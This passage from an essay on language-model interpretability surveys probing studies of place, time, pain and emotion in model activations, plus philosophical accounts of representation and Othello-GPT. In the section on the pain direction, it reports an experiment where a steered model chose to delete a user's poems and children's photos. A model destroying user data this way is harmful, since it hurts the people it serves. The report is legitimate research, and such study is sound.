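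Gurnee and Tegmark also switched off neurons that tracked location. Without one of them, the model became worse at predicting "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in the region. Switching off another most harmed predictions about climate, especially tropical climates, so that neuron may respond to climate more than to coordinates. These experiments are evidence that the model uses something correlated with place and date. However, they are small, and Gurnee and Tegmark list only the contexts in which each switched-off neuron mattered most.

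Gurnee and Tegmark raised a more basic objection themselves. If the states merely marked Lyon and Marseille as French, a linear probe could learn the average latitude of French places and predict it for both. The map would then come from the probe, with the model supplying only country labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For Llama-2-70B, this share averaged 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it had not, compared with 50% for random predictions. The probe tended to put an omitted country in the right direction but at the wrong position.

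They called this weak evidence for a map, since the internal states could also mark larger regions. Some later writers have been less cautious. In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) cites the result alongside experiments on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, and concludes that "the world model is in the activations, not the tokens".

### The same probes on word vectors

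Researchers had already found geography in word statistics. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) recovered the relative positions of cities from patterns in which words occur together, and Louwerse and Benesh (2012) reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found that early language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than static word embeddings did. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and that the Rome study used small models, but they didn't test static embeddings on their own data.

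Barenholtz applied the same type of probe to word vectors for the places and historical figures, with the same split between training and test names. The vectors came from three public collections, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. The probe received the average of the vectors for the words in each name instead of a model's internal state, so no network processed the name. R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and from 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. In the same study, Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for years of death.

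Most of Llama's lead over the static vectors came from the layers that process the name. The larger size of its states explains little of the lead, since compressing them from 4,096 numbers to 300 lowered R² by only about 0.02. Combining the tokens of a name doesn't explain it alone, because averaging Llama's input embeddings over those tokens gave about the same scores as the static vectors. The layers also produced most of the gain in Pythia-2.8B, the other language model that Barenholtz tested. The much smaller Pythia-160m, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examined, gained little from its later layers.

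With averaged word vectors, "Georgia" gets the same vector whether it means the country or the American state. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the held-out names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector, and these names are somewhat easier for every method.

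| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R² for year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
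| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama on years of death when judged by R². But their median error on coordinates is 2,448 km, twice Pythia's, while Llama's is 758 km. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements.

The comparison also favours the article vectors because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article in advance, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which Georgia, for example, is meant. The article vectors and the places in the test also both come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz therefore uses the vectors to show that fixed associations can produce high probe scores, and doesn't claim that they are a fair competitor to a language model.

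### Country labels or a map?

Barenholtz compared the probes with an oracle, a predictor that is given each place's true country and outputs the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model's. An oracle given only the century in which someone died had an R² of 1.00 after rounding. A probe could therefore reach a high R² even if the model's states contained only country and century labels.

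A map should also put places in the right order within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates, then correlated the remainders. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation for years of death was 0.12 for Llama and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from sorting names into the right country or century.

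The result for centuries is less damaging to a timeline than it sounds. Suppose the states contained a continuous but blurry timeline, with errors of the same typical size in every century. If f is the share of the variation in death years that lies within centuries, the correlation we should expect within a century is

r = √( f R² / (f R² + 1 − R²) )

Only 0.4% of the variation lies within centuries (f = 0.004). With R² = 0.78, the formula gives 0.12, which matches Barenholtz's figure for Llama and is close to the measured values for GloVe, Word2Vec and Pythia. A probe that is typically wrong by almost a century can hardly order people who died in the same century. An imprecise timeline would produce this weak ordering, but so would vocabulary that changes gradually over time.

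For places, the same formula gives 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, well above Llama's 0.35 and 0.23. The probe's predictions do seem to cluster places by country more than an evenly blurred map would.

But Llama's states contain more detail than this probe extracted. In another experiment, Barenholtz removed from the states everything a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The overall R² fell almost to zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably gave this detail little weight because differences between countries account for nearly all the variation. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country, correlations of 0.46 and 0.39 remained. The states therefore carry information about position within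 a country, and much of it cannot be predicted linearly from the static vectors. It could still consist of finer labels, such as provinces.

The hardest test left one whole continent out of training at a time. Every set of vectors then had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average of the true coordinates. Llama scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, Llama's median longitude error was about 150 degrees, so the probe placed much of the continent on the other side of the world.

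Despite this failure, the model could have a consistent inner map in its own coordinates, which the probe converts wrongly outside the regions it was trained on. A probe trained without the Americas has hardly any examples from far west of Greenwich, so it has to extrapolate there. But if no one can read the map without examples from every continent, it is hard to tell apart from a set of regional labels.

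The language models did slightly better than the static vectors on the equivalent test for dates. When a whole period of history was left out, Llama's R² was 0.19 and Pythia's was 0.11, while all the static vectors that Barenholtz reports scored below zero. Llama's states may therefore order time somewhat more generally than static vectors do. The effect is weak, though, and the largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, released in 2023.

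### Word associations as information

Barenholtz also looked at which words have vectors close to those of place names from different parts of the world. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. Names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "Mozambican". The similarity of these words to a place's name has a correlation of up to 0.45 with the place's latitude or longitude, although none of the words states a coordinate.

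These associations exist because of facts about the world. Dengue is a tropical disease, so people mention it when they write about tropical places. If Timbuktu were in Norway, people writing about it would mention snow and fjords, and its static vector would be different. The coin-toss argument about the capital of X also applies here. If we hold the name fixed and let the training text vary, even a static vector carries information about where the place is.

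Barenholtz's results suggest that superficial statistics about words can reflect the real world quite accurately, and that Gurnee and Tegmark therefore posed a false choice between "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world. An R² above 0.5 from static vectors is evidence that training text contains a lot of geographic information. Llama's smaller errors show that its states make more of that information usable. Barenholtz's results do weaken the stronger claim that the model has organised these facts into a map.

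Barenholtz recommends testing for a map with places whose locations differ from what their names and associations suggest. One example would be a Brazilian town founded by Germans, with a German name and a well-known beer festival. If a model learned the town's position from a single sentence about its distance from São Paulo, and a probe then placed it in Brazil at the right distance from other towns, shared vocabulary would be a poor explanation.

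### A direction for pain

Researchers have also decoded feelings from models' internal states. When a prompt only names a place, the model must have learned the location in training. But a text about a cut finger already describes a painful situation, so the question is what the model's states add to the associations of the words.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wrote 200 short sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half described physical, psychological, social or moral pain, or cognitive pain (confusion or repeated failure). The other half described fear, anger, misfortune, painless sensations or neutral events. They subtracted the average state for the non-painful sentences from the average for the painful ones, then removed the main patterns of variation among the non-painful sentences. The resulting direction separated the two groups in all 25 open models they tested.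 On held-out sentences, a painful sentence had a 91% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a non-painful one, depending on the model.

Barenholtz repeated this procedure with averaged word vectors and got 85% to 88%. An independent review had got 73% with simple keyword counts. The word vectors also reproduced a pattern that Tagliabue and colleagues had cited as evidence that the direction was specific to pain. In the language models, the direction overlapped little with directions for fear and negative emotion, with cosines of 0.12 and 0.21 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But Tagliabue and colleagues had obtained it by subtracting sentences about fear and anger, which automatically reduces the overlap. When they instead built all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Word vectors gave similar figures under both methods.

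Static vectors did not reproduce other results. The static direction scored only 66% to 71% at telling pain from intense positive experiences, but the direction from every language model separated the two. Pain and sadness also overlapped more in the language models, with an average cosine of 0.38, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for the static vectors.

In a revised version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues responded with their own static-embedding test, which used 420 short conversations. A user insulted, rejected or threatened the model in some conversations and described their own suffering in others. In the language models, the pain direction responded more strongly to harm aimed at the model than to the user's suffering, by 1.03 standard deviations on average. In four sets of static vectors, the differences were 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44. Changing the painful sentences from "I" to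 "he", "she" or "they" also lowered the score sharply in the language models, but lowered it much less or raised it in the static vectors.

Conversations where the model is harmed differ from those where the user suffers in content as well as target, so the researchers rewrote some of the insults to target the user, changing as little else as possible. For example, "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, erasing about half of its increase over neutral conversations. This is good evidence that the models' internal states carry information about whom the words target.

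Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that correlations between words alone cannot explain these properties, but their test supports this only for averages of static word vectors. Averaging discards word order, and a language model can learn much richer patterns of word use. The conversation also states who insulted whom, so a state can register this without containing anything from beyond the context. The researchers add that, because they read the states just before the model's reply, the direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next rather than specifically the model's own.

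Barenholtz's method can't show how altering a model's states affects its behaviour, because static vectors don't produce any. Tagliabue and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B to stop denying that it has feelings, then added the pain direction to its states and made it choose between two buttons. One button would delete the user's poems and photographs of their children, and the other would turn on a desk lamp. The model chose deletion 83% of the time with the pain direction added, 10% of the time with a sadness direction, and never with neither.

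The direction clearly affects the model's choices, but the model didn't behave as if it wanted relief. With the vector added, it pressed a button labelled as relieving its pain 56% of the time, compared with 86% without the vector, even though pressing it carried no penalty. When separate prompts asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions in 52% of cases. When users insulted or belittled the model without any added vector, it never chose to delete the photographs in 560 attempts. Adding the direction at an artificially high strength may disrupt decisions in a way that its ordinary levels do not.

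### Emotions in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors in a similar way. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, and told it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. They then averaged the model's states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. The vectors also responded to new prompts that implied an emotion, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as encoding the broad concept of each emotion.

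The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a small Qwen model had written for an independent replication, following the same instructions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on held-out topics, where random guessing would get about 8%. Even the fixed vectors for the emotion words, with no stories to learn from, got 28% to 33%. Banning the emotion word from a story therefore doesn't rule out word association, because a story about a desperate man who has lost his job and faces arrest can still be full of words that often occur near "desperate". Barenholtz had no access to Claude's internal states, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better they would do.

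Sofroniew and colleagues ran another test whose result would be hard to reproduce by averaging word vectors. They varied only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" between safe and dangerous doses, and the activity of the emotion vectors changed with it. Since the sentence doesn't mention which doses are dangerous, the model must have learned that in training. It may have learned it by associating large doses with alarming words, but that association would itself be information about medicine.

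They also changed the model's preferences by adding the vectors to its states. The model chose between pairs of activities, and they converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose activation best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them the most. Barenholtz considers these effects outside the scope of the static baseline and suggests that they and the graded doses are most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

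### Descriptions in words

Another way to read a state is to insert it into a second language model and ask that model a question about it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the answers reveal anything beyond the original text. Suppose the state comes from the words "United States" and the question is about the country's currency. If the second model outputs "dollar", it may have read this fact from the state, or it may have recovered the words "United States" from the state and supplied the currency from its own training. The second explanation is a serious possibility because a state almost always determines its context.

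Li and colleagues compared two such methods with a model that received only the text. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method and the text-only model both answered 64% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the better method answered 61% correctly, compared with 68% for the text-only model. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the internal states, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. When the states for all tokens were available, this was about as accurate as the better method.

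In these tests, the model under study and the model describing it were based on the same original model, so they had similar knowledge and it was unclear which one had supplied a fact. A further experiment controlled for this and found that the descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge. This is a flaw in the reading method, and the states may still contain the facts. Slocum and colleagues trained models to accept a baking temperature of 450°F, and such models could be used for a better test. If a describing model that had never seen this claim read the figure from such a model's state, for a prompt that mentioned no temperature, the figure would almost certainly have come from the state.

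## When does a state that carries information represent something?

A successful probe shows that a state carries information about something, but not that the state represents it. Even an untrained network's states depend on the user's words, so they can carry information about anything that correlates with those words, such as the user's mood or the local weather. If carrying information were enough for representation, the untrained network would represent all of these things.

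Mutual information is also symmetric, with I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so the rain carries exactly as much information about the network's state as the state carries about the rain. But nobody would say that the rain represents the network's state. Yetman notes that this symmetry would be a problem for any account of representation that relied on information alone.

Under Dretske's stricter definition, a signal can't carry false information, so a state that represented only the information it carried could never be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a theory can avoid this problem by using a looser notion of information, or by allowing a state to sometimes represent something without carrying that information.

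Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for states that stand in for something and so help explain what a system does.

### Three criteria and four conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the way people explain a model's mistakes. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three criteria:

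- **Information:** the model's states carry information about the property, here the part of speech.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

On this account, a state is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though the input had a property that it lacks. This can happen because the earlier layers malfunction or because they work normally on an unusual input. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a strict definition.

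Yetman's account has four conditions. A system's internal state R represents a feature z if all of them hold:

- **Information:** R carries information about z, so I(R;z) > 0.
- **Exploitability:** the system can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z.
- **Role:** R is part of the causal mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman illustrates the four conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilt milk couldn't exploit the information it carries about the streets. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, as when a driver can still find the way from a new starting point. The fourth condition rules out the ink at the printing factory. Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation, but stays neutral on whether each is necessary.

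A probe gives evidence about the first two conditions. Yetman compares it to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too. Likewise, if a small linear probe can extract a fact, the much larger network probably could as well. But the network may not extract it, as in the experiment where a probe often found the right answer after the model had chosen a wrong one.

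### The map of Toronto

Yetman rejects Harding's third criterion, that representation should help explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should help explain its failures. Yetman argues that a system can fail despite representing accurately and succeed despite misrepresenting. A driver who has an accurate map but lines up its north with the compass's south will reliably get lost. Another driver's map may be right about the highways and wrong about everything else, but it will work well as long as the driver stays on the highways.

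These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but they are a weaker objection to the criterion itself. Harding requires only that a state can be wrong, and accepts that a wrong state doesn't always make performance worse. The map with the wrong side streets meets this requirement because it misrepresents those streets even if the driver never needs them. Both philosophers therefore accept that representations can be wrong, but they disagree about whether the test should require this.

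Yetman leaves open what fixes a state's content, which is the subject of separate theories, and this can make it unclear whether a state is wrong. Suppose a model's state tracks whether the user has said that it is raining, and the model recommends an umbrella on that basis. If the user lies, the state could be wrong about the rain or right about what the user said. Yetman's conditions seem to allow either reading, since the state carries information about both the rain and the user's words, and the advice depends on the state.

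Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether representation should be tied to a particular task. Harding's criteria determine whether a state represents a property for one task, such as judging grammar. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A representation that explained only one journey would explain much less.

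Yetman is right that this generality is part of what makes representations useful in explanations. But an experiment tests particular tasks, and its results may not carry over to others. The truth direction that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma worked on ordinary questions but reversed during role-play. Yetman also accepts that robustness depends on the environment. BERT, for example, sometimes relied on the rule that one sentence follows from another if it uses only words from the other. By this rule, "the man bit the dog" follows from "the dog bit the man". The rule works well on some common test sets and fails badly on others, so whether BERT's behaviour counts as robust depends on which cases we want to explain. A researcher following either account would have to specify the conditions under which the state plays its role.

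### What counts as a world model

People often ask whether language models have a "world model", and mean different things by it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f₁ the layers that turn the data into an internal state. The network contains a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that, at least approximately,

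g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the data come from a camera, and φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan. The function g, which might be a linear probe, computes the same position from the network's internal state. As with probes, g has to be simple, or its success would reveal little about the network.

Even with simple functions, the definition includes some trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. For example, a linear probe might recover a pendulum's velocity from the states of a network that receives the pendulum's position at successive moments. But subtracting one position from the next gives the approximate velocity, so the probe's success would not be evidence that the network had computed it.

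A world model is "emergent" only if it can't be read from the network's output by a function as simple as the one that reads it from the internal states. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to compute something like their sentiment, so finding sentiment in its states is unsurprising. In 2017, researchers found a more surprising case, a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews.

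A world model is "causal" if it affects what the network does. The 2017 researchers tested this by fixing the neuron's activation while the network wrote. The network produced negative reviews when they set the activation to zero and positive ones when they set it to one. The sentiment model explains only one aspect of the output, since the neuron doesn't determine each character. For general-purpose systems, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect at most "local" world models, which work only for some subjects or situations.

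They doubted that anyone had shown that Llama-2 learned the map in its states, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map. Barenholtz's later comparison with static vectors suggests that they were partly right. But those statistics come from training text, and a prompt that contains only a place's name doesn't include them. So if the statistics count as the input, a map could fail the "learned" condition and still carry information from beyond the context.

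Researchers can also overlook a shortcut in the input. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tests whether a model's states, just before it chooses a path, encode where the other paths would lead. In an early version of the experiment, a probe could get the answer by identifying the chosen option and eliminating it. After a redesign removed this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, a difference that could easily be chance. As Sion notes, this doesn't show that the model lacks such representations, since a different probe might find them.

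### Changing the state to test its use

To find out whether a model uses the information in a state, researchers change the state and watch what the model does. The simplest way is to add a vector, as in concept injection, but here the vector points from one value of a feature towards another, such as from "noun" towards "verb". If the state represents parts of speech, the model should then treat a noun as a verb. The change in output has to match the change made to the state, because damaging almost any part of a network can alter its output. Yetman gives the example of an intervention on part-of-speech information that only makes a model worse at telling dogs from horses. That result wouldn't be evidence that the model uses the state to represent parts of speech.

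One vector can carry information about several properties, so an edit intended to change one may change others. Harding proposes checking that probes for other properties give roughly the same results before and after the edit. If editing the information about part of speech also changes the result of a probe for the subject's gender, researchers can't tell which change altered the model's behaviour.

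An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may have another route to the same output. Hochman and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in factual recall. Researchers can test for it by running the same input several times, blocking each route in turn and then both together.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. Kenneth Li describes the experiment in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). He and his colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, 0.01% of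 its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network, for each square to detect whether it was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7% on Othello-GPT and 26.2% on an untrained copy of it. The board was therefore much harder to extract from the untrained network's states, even though those states also determine the board.

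Next, the researchers altered the states while the model was running so that they corresponded to a different board, for example one where the disc on E6 was white instead of black. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average error of only 0.12 squares. The method worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, such as two separate blocks of discs. The model can't have learned what to do on those boards by remembering games that contained them.

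This comes close to meeting all of Harding's criteria. The states carry information about the board, and the model uses that information to choose legal moves. After the edit, the state also misrepresents the game. The moves in the context put a black disc on E6, but the later layers choose moves as though the disc were white.

The original probes had to be non-linear. Yetman reports that Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a simpler description of the board, in which each disc belongs either to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe could read this, and adding a vector that changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" changed the predicted moves accordingly. A weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can't give the disc's colour, because "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn.

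Nanda and colleagues also found that the model doesn't always depend on the board state it computes. Late in a game, it often computes its next move before it finishes computing the board, probably because almost every empty square is then a legal move. The states can represent the board throughout a game even if the model relies on them less towards the end.

Although Othello-GPT is good evidence of representation, its states carry no information about the board beyond the context. The moves and the rules determine the board completely, so

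H(board | moves) = 0 and therefore I(board; S | moves) = 0

Training taught the model to work out the position from the moves, which made the information usable. The rules are the same in every game, so there is no uncertainty about them for the state to reduce. Representing something is different from carrying information from beyond the context, so an experiment can show that a state represents something without showing that it carries such information.

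### Editing a fact from training

Testing both requires a fact that isn't in the context. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with the neuron that tracked release dates came close to such a test. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, intervened on numeric facts more systematically. They looked for directions in a model's states that track properties such as a person's year of birth, then shifted the states along those directions. As they moved the state further along the birth-year direction, the model gave increasingly late birth years for Karl Popper, such as 1929 and 1957, although he was born in 1902.

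Popper's name doesn't contain his birth year, so the information must have come from training. The intervention adds evidence that the model uses something along that direction when it answers, but it is less clear what. A direction for "the year the model is about to write" would change the answer in the same way as a direction for "the year Popper was born".

Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking questions whose answers depend on the birth year without stating it. Suppose they shifted the state from 1902 to 1929 and asked whether Popper was alive when the First World War began. If the state is a record about Popper, the model's answer should be no, and its estimate of his age in 1950 should also change. If only the stated year changed, the state would be more like a draft of the answer. Yetman's demand for robust behaviour is useful here because success on one kind of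 question would leave both explanations open.

### Mappings that can find anything

Interventions can also mislead. They rely on a mapping between the network's numbers and the feature that researchers think they are changing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, researchers can make practically any network appear to follow any algorithm that solves its task.

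Causal abstraction compares interventions on a network with interventions on a proposed algorithm. One study of this method included the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABBA, as in this example, or ABAB. It answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. If we replace the variable's value with one from an ABAB sentence, the algorithm answers "Kristi".

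To perform the same swap in the network, researchers use a reversible function φ that rewrites a state as two groups of numbers. One group, a, is supposed to hold the inner variable, and the other, b, holds everything else. They take the first group from a second sentence's state, combine it with the second group from the original, and convert the result back:

φ(S₁) = (a₁, b₁)

φ(S₂) = (a₂, b₂)

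S′ = φ⁻¹(a₂, b₁)

The network then continues from S′. If its answer matches the altered algorithm's answer, the swap counts as a success. Researchers train φ to maximize the number of successful swaps, then test it on new examples.

The proof assumes that every input gives a different state, the same property that makes it possible to recover a text from its states. φ can therefore, in principle, identify the input from the state and calculate the value of the algorithm's variable. The proof also assumes that, for each possible answer, some state at that layer would make the network give it. So φ⁻¹ can convert each combination of a and b into a state that leads to the required answer. The mapping performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to output the result. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough neurons to match up with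 the algorithm's parts, and that it solves the task.

In the experiments, even the last assumption was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned to complete the sentences. With a non-linear mapping, however, the swaps succeeded every time in randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most powerful mapping gave nearly perfect results throughout training, even though the model didn't start to learn the task until about step 3,000. If an intervention can succeed in a network that can't do the task, its success in a trained network is no evidence that the network follows the algorithm being tested.

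An obvious reply is that researchers should allow only simple mappings. The experiments give this some support, since linear mappings worked better as the model's own ability rose and were nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg include a similar restriction in their definition of a world model.

But it is hard to justify any particular restriction on the mapping. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively convincing but say they can't support this with a formal argument. Even the linear mapping sometimes succeeded more often than the network itself answered correctly, so it may have learned part of the task too. A strict restriction can also hide a representation that the model uses. Researchers who allowed only linear probes and labelled Othello discs as black or white would have missed the model's representation of the board. The right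 restriction depends on how the network encodes the feature, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. There may be too many possible explanations for the data to single one out, in which case restricting them helps. Or the network may have several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions. Limiting φ to linear functions addresses only the first problem.

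Researchers can also test whether a mapping works on cases unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the non-linear mapping mostly failed. It had apparently learned to produce particular names instead of finding a general variable for the sentence pattern. Another check is to run the same analysis on randomised networks and compare the results.

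The objection is weaker against the Othello result, because the researchers trained their probes to read the board, not to produce the right moves, so the moves that followed an edit were an independent test. Sutter and colleagues, by contrast, trained φ directly to make the network give the required answer. The objection applies even less to the linear edits by Nanda and colleagues, because adding one vector to flip a disc can do little of the calculation of which moves are legal. Heinzerling and Inui's shifts along a direction have a similar advantage.

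### The lookup-table alternative

Some critics describe language models as enormous lookup tables that store inputs with suitable outputs. If that were all they did, there would be little reason to credit them with representations in Harding and Yetman's sense.

Yetman's main reply is that a simple lookup table can't handle new cases. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. Li and his colleagues trained another copy of Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, although many of the positions had not appeared in its training games.

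Yetman's second example is a colour experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model 60 pairs of colour names and RGB codes, which are three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and then tested it on codes from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired the names and codes at random. The model scored 36% when they shifted all the pairings systematically, so that each was unfamiliar but the relations between the colours stayed the same. Memorising pairs would not easily explain this, but the model still failed on nearly two thirds of the colours, so whatever it had learned about their structure was limited.

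Success on new cases doesn't prove representation either, as Yetman acknowledges. Suppose Maha gets home from her children's school by an unfamiliar route. She may have a map in her head, but she could also have tried every road, or taken every right turn and happened to arrive. Someone who knows only that she arrived can't tell how she did it. This is why the edits to Othello-GPT's states are better evidence of representation than its record of legal moves.

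A more flexible kind of table groups similar inputs together. Yetman imagines a translation system that compares words by their pairs of letters. The word "kitty" is new to the system but shares several pairs with "kitten", so the system translates it as *chaton*, the French for "kitten". Yetman argues that such a system still relies on representation, because its groups are stored representations of features of the input.

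This reply works, but it makes representation easier to achieve. The system's groups represent spelling, not cats, so it would probably translate "kitchen" as *chaton* too. Showing that a model has representations in Yetman's sense therefore doesn't show that it represents the things its words refer to.

For many facts, a model has to use some form of lookup. No rule would let it work out Popper's birth year from his name, so the weights have to store the year or something that determines it. But a model that retrieves a stored fact can still represent it if later processing uses the result in more than one way. This seems to have happened with the false baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted. A table that paired questions with answers could return the new temperature, but its answers to related questions wouldn't change as a result.

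## Are the states about the world or only about text?

Suppose a direction in a model's internal states tracks whether the context is about Paris, and the model uses that direction to answer questions. The direction correlates with the city, the word "Paris", sentences about the city, and the beliefs of the people who wrote those sentences. Showing that the model uses the direction doesn't settle which of these the direction represents.

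### One state, many causes

A city affects a model's internal state only through a chain of people, texts and weights. Each link correlates with its neighbours, so a state that carries information about one usually carries some about the others, and correlation alone doesn't settle which one the state is about. The same problem arises for perception. Light from a tree forms an image on the retina, which triggers activity in the brain. That activity correlates with both the tree and the image, yet we see the tree.

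Whether a state is wrong depends on what we take it to be about. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that gave 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes. The resulting state is wrong if it is about cakes, but correct if it is about the documents' content. If it is about the writer's beliefs, it is hard to assess, because the writer was another language model.

In ordinary text, though, the states could plausibly represent writers' beliefs. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Two kinds each believed a different set of statements, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. The articles didn't identify their authors, but a linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started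 the network from the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of the statements it generated matched that author's beliefs. Nothing in the set-up made one author right and another wrong, so the network's states represented what the authors believed.

### What the state indicates

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske answered the problem of the causal chain partly by appealing to perceptual constancy. A coin casts a round image on the eye from above and an elliptical one from the side, but it looks like a round coin from both positions. The experience therefore indicates the coin's shape without indicating which image reached the eye.

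A language model's complete state almost always differs between contexts, but part of it, such as a single direction, can stay the same when the wording changes. For example, the states for "the capital of France" and "the City of Light" could have a part in common. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that probes they built from English templates also worked fairly well on Spanish translations. A part that stays the same across wordings doesn't indicate any particular word, but it might still indicate only that the text is about Paris, since all of these wordings are text. That interpretation would be harder to defend if the same part also responded to an unlabelled photograph of the Eiffel Tower.

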